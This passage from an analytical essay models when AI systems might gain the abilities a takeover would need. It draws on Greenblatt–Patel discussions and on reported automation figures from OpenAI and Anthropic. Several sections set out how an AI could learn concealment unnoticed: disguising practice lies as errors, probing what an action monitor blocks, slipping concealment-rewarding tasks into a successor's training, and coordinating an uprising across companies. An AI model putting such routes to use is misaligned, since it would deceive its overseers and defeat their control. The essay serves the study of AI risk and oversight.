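If the supply manager's planning had a loading of 1 and its concealment a loading of 0.5, its employer would have ten years in which the system could plan a takeover but couldn't hide it. Faster progress would shorten this period without changing which ability came first. If competence rose by 3 points a year, the period would last about 3.3 years.

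In the table, four points of targeted training would cut the wait for concealment from 14 years to 6, so neglecting that training gives the employer 8 extra years. At the faster rate of progress, the gain is only about 2.7 years. The last row shows the strictest version of the distinct-skills view, on which general progress never produces the ability and four points of training aren't enough either.

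The model treats the threshold as fixed, although overseers will probably have better tools each year. If those tools raised the threshold by 0.5 points a year, an ability with a loading of 1 would take 8 years to reach it, one with a loading of 0.8 would take about 17, and one with a loading of 0.5 would never reach it. But the threshold could fall, for example if AI's work became too complicated for people to check.

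### Forecasts and warning signs

On the redirected-competence view, a forecast of general competence is also a forecast of when AI could attempt a takeover. Greenblatt's median dates are about 2031 for AI that can do all AI research without people and about 2033 for AI that can learn any job and do it better than people. Once the first arrives, he thinks the second would probably follow within a year.

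On the distinct-skills view, a forecaster also has to predict when somebody will train the missing ability. That could depend on a decision by an intelligence service or a mistake in grading, and neither follows a predictable trend.

On the intermediate view, the timing of a takeover depends on the slowest necessary ability. If a takeover needs planning, persuasion and concealment, with loadings of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, it is 14 years away, and a breakthrough in persuasion alone wouldn't bring it closer.

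An average can mislead forecasters who don't know the loading. If the loading for concealment is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5, the average wait is 9 years, but there is a 50% chance that the wait is only 4 years. In that case, a government that prepared for 9 years would be 5 years late.

The views also differ on how reassuring it is when nothing goes wrong. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that its AI systems are plotting. If plotters are bad at concealment and a year of monitoring would expose them 90% of the time, a year without an incident lowers the chance to about 2%. If they are good at it and monitoring would expose them only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%.

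If concealment lags behind other abilities, people should see clumsy plots before competent ones, but even a long delay between the two helps only if people act on the warning. Patel expects them to react. He thinks that if an AI killed 1,000 people to increase a company's quarterly profits, for example, society might insist on solving the problem before going any further. Greenblatt finds this plausible but can also imagine a weaker reaction. Developers might suppress the particular behaviour that people had noticed without fixing its cause. Or incidents might become rarer as they became more serious, and the US and China might accept the risk because each feared falling behind the other.

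People who want to lengthen the delay would also take different steps. On the distinct-skills view, they could discourage training in a few abilities that most customers don't want, while on the redirected-competence view they would have to slow general progress, which is much harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of the model's possible hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models.

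### What should evaluators measure?

If the redirected-competence view is right, evaluators can learn most of what they need to know about capability from general tests of long and difficult work. They should then spend much of their effort on propensity, because a sufficiently competent AI would need only the goal of taking over. If the distinct-skills view is right, evaluators need to test each necessary ability directly. They also need to know how the model has been trained, since a new set of training tasks could change the result within weeks.

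On the intermediate view, evaluators should concentrate on the slowest necessary ability and measure how fast it improves relative to general competence. Suppose the supply manager's general competence rises from 6 to 7 in a year while its concealment rises from 3 to 3.5, which fits a loading of 0.5. If its concealment rises to 5 instead, general progress explains only 0.5 points of the increase. Evaluators should then look for the source of the other 1.5 points, such as a grader that has been rewarding reports that hide problems.

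They should also briefly train a copy of the model on concealment and test it again. If this adds 4 points to its score, the ability is 6 years away instead of 14 for anyone willing to do the same training.

### Claims that a model lacks one ability

A developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it can't hide a plan from its overseers. This argument works only if every realistic way of taking over requires concealment. The model must also be bad at concealment, rather than holding back during testing, and must stay bad at it for as long as people use the model.

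On the redirected-competence view, a model that was superb at everything else and hopeless at concealment would be very surprising, so evaluators should check for a faulty test before they trust the result. On the distinct-skills view, the result is believable and the developer's argument could be a good one, but the developer would need to say when it stops holding. In the model above, an AI with a score of 3 in concealment is 7 points short of the threshold. Four points of targeted training would leave it 3 points short, and general progress would make up the rest in 6 years, or in 2 at the faster rate.

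A released model doesn't become more competent unless it keeps learning, so the argument may hold for that model for a long time. But the developer can't assume it holds for the next model.

Danger can also increase before AI reaches the threshold named in a safety argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it.

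### Could an AI acquire the missing ability?

In *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Philosophical Multicore, Michael Dickens warned against assuming that AI will get better at what it already does well but never learn anything new. In 2021, AI couldn't reliably do arithmetic, and it couldn't write code by itself until 2025. By August 2026 it was settling old mathematical conjectures, though almost always by finding counterexamples. Dickens doesn't claim to know which skills will come next or in what order.

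His warning applies to anyone who feels safe because current AI is bad at concealment. But his examples are arithmetic, programming and mathematics, which developers wanted AI to be good at and where they could check the answers. The examples are therefore better evidence of how fast AI can gain abilities that companies value than of how fast it can gain abilities they neglect.

An AI might also learn a neglected ability on the job, as Greenblatt expects future systems to do with unfamiliar work. What one system learns could then spread to others. Greenblatt imagines AI-run companies that trade the contents of their memory stores for ordinary business reasons. If the AI supply manager at one firm had worked out what its auditors overlook, a manager at another firm might get that information without taking any risks itself. It would still have to adapt the information to different auditors.

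Automated AI research could bring neglected abilities sooner by increasing general competence faster and by making targeted training cheaper. Greenblatt says companies already use huge amounts of AI labour to build training environments. If AI could cheaply build an environment for almost any skill, someone might train an ability that had never been worth the wages of human experts.

### How far has AI automated its own development?

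OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reports that AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work by mid-August 2026, and that before June they had worked less in total than the people did. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

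But people still directed much of the work. Over six months, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny part of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people chose the company's research priorities.

Anthropic published its own figures later in September. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records. Claude investigated how much AI had contributed to them, and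 a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so the 26% depends on Claude's assessment of its own contribution.

These figures don't show how much faster AI is improving. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That is compatible with the 26%, because if a quarter of the work took no time and the rest went at its old pace, the whole would be only about a third faster. The slowest steps also limit the overall pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at the company as Claude produced more code.

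In the model of the delay, doubling the rate of general progress would reduce the ten-year gap between planning and concealment to five years. Anthropic's estimate suggests that AI's help hasn't yet doubled that rate.

AI is also still weak at open-ended research, which is harder than reproducing published results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI reproduced about 20% of published results in one test in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and additional computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

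The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done almost all the engineering by themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but they gave up on promising ideas after weak tests. One planned to explore three methods over 36 to 48 hours and stopped after about five hours. An AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They left more than half their budget for AI use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they found nearly all the same faults.

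These faults would also hinder a takeover attempt. An AI that stops exploring after five hours, and doesn't change course when its approach isn't working, is unlikely to carry out a plan that takes years. But the study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. And nobody outside the companies knows how much of AI development needs original research. Much of that work may consist of improving scores that a computer can check, and AI already does that well.

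The study also shows how hard it is to predict which abilities will come first. Before the tests, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators to predict the results. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix, but the agents didn't.

### If AI research takes off

Automation could shorten the delay much more if AI eventually did all the research. Greenblatt's median guess is that this would produce four or five years' worth of progress in one year.

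Suppose general competence rises by 1 point a year until it reaches 10 in year 4, when AI takes over the research, and then rises by 4 points a year. Concealment, with a loading of 0.5, would reach the threshold after 6.5 years instead of 14, only 2.5 years after planning. If the faster growth lasted one year and the old rate then returned, concealment would reach the threshold after 11 years. So how much neglect protects people may depend on how long the faster growth lasts.

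An AI building its successor would also face a problem that Patel raised. It could quickly check whether the new model was better at mathematics, but it might need months or years to find out whether the model was better at running a business. Patel pointed out that people had to use GPT-4.5 before they learned it was disappointing. General progress might therefore be fast in areas where AI could test its work and much slower elsewhere.

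### Could an AI learn secrecy in secret?

An AI would seem to need the ability to conceal things already in order to learn it without anyone noticing. If the supply manager needs to tell 200 practice lies, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, its chance of finishing undetected is about 13%. If the risk per lie is 0.1%, that chance rises to about 82%.

The manager could reduce the risk by practising with lies that look like ordinary mistakes. If it often gets delivery dates wrong, nobody is likely to be suspicious of one more wrong date. It could also start with overseers that are easy to fool.

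Some of those overseers may be other AI systems. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August 2026. A monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about 1 in 47,000 of the agents' decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further review, and about 50 of those went to a person.

When the first monitor blocks an action, a plotting agent may learn at once what triggers a block. That feedback could be useful to the agent, and liars don't usually get it so quickly. But if the monitor lets an action through, the agent still can't tell whether the second system has flagged it. Anthropic could also use the blocked actions to identify an agent that kept testing the limits.

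An AI working on its successor might need to deceive people only once. It could add training tasks that reward concealment and describe them as something harmless. The next model would be able to conceal things without having practised on its real overseers. Greenblatt describes a similar possibility, in which the AIs responsible for aligning the next model give it bad values instead. This would require fewer AIs to work together than an open attempt to seize power.

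People might find it hard to trace such a change. Greenblatt told Patel that Google DeepMind had noticed its models producing despondent text in which they constantly called themselves failures. Staff traced the problem to one fine-tuning dataset, but it persisted even after they removed every example that looked despondent. This account is second-hand, and nobody intended to create the habit. It doesn't show that an AI could pass on a difficult skill in the same way.

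However, developers could accidentally teach an AI concealment by rewarding hidden cheating. The AI wouldn't have to arrange this training or keep it secret, because the developers would be running it.

### Could an AI do without the missing ability?

Even an AI that never acquired the missing ability might succeed without it. The first chess programs to beat the best human players probably had a poorer feel for the game, but they made up for it by examining far more moves. An AI that was bad at politics might similarly rely on its other strengths.

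In Greenblatt's example, those strengths are research and industry. AI systems that designed chips and robots, built factories and developed better AI could build much of the future economy, and people might not understand what was happening inside it. Patel compared this to arriving in the 18th century able to build steamships, telegraphs and Maxim guns (an early machine gun). Someone who could do that wouldn't need to be good at persuading Parliament.

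But the visitor to the 18th century would first need iron, coal, workers and a place to build. Until the guns were ready, a few soldiers could close the workshop. AI systems would likewise need people to give them factories, money and robots, and if people were reluctant, getting these might take a lot of political skill.

In Greenblatt's scenario, people willingly put AI in charge of companies, research and robots because it does the work well and their competitors are doing the same. Customers may pay for AI that can run a factory even if they won't pay for AI that can manipulate a parliament. So even if market demand does little to improve AI's political skill, it could still give AI enough power to take over without that skill.

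His scenario also contains substitutes for the three abilities most often named:

- **Deception of overseers:** The AIs may not need to hide a plot that nobody can understand. Greenblatt imagines an AI that reports a conspiracy to the people in charge. They investigate, can't follow what the other AIs are doing, and conclude that nothing is wrong.
- **Covert coordination:** The AIs may not need to agree on anything in advance. One starts to take over, and the others see that this is a good moment to join in. This is more likely if they have similar motives, perhaps because developers trained them on data from the same earlier models.
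- **Strategic patience:** No AI has to keep a secret plan for years. Each one tries to get a high score on its current task, and taking over becomes an attractive way to do so only after people have given AI control of the economy.

These substitutes all depend on how much control people have given up. If overseers understand most of what AI does, AI systems plotting a takeover still have to hide it. If AI controls only a few warehouses, other systems have little reason to join one that suddenly rebels.

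Patel also doubted that so many AIs would join in. He could see how a company might train thousands of agents to work as a team, but not why they would side with other companies' agents against everyone else. Greenblatt answered that companies' models have partly shared origins, and that companies might link their AIs' memories. Neither makes an uprising certain, and an AI loyal to its own company might help stop one.

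An AI's opponents may also learn to exploit the ability it lacks. Players far below the top level have beaten very strong Go programs by finding a weakness in how the programs judge certain positions. AI systems that controlled many factories but were bad at politics might be easy to turn against one another or talk into a poor settlement. People would need time to find such weaknesses, though, and they might not have much if they faced a robot army.

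If AI could take over in more than one way, the quickest determines the date. Suppose a secret plot needs concealment, which takes 14 years in the model. An industrial takeover needs control of enough factories and skill at manufacturing, which has a loading of 0.8 and takes 6.5 years. If people hand over those factories in year 9, AI could attempt a takeover then, and the neglect of concealment would no longer protect anyone. If they wait until year 20, the secret plot becomes possible first, in year 14.
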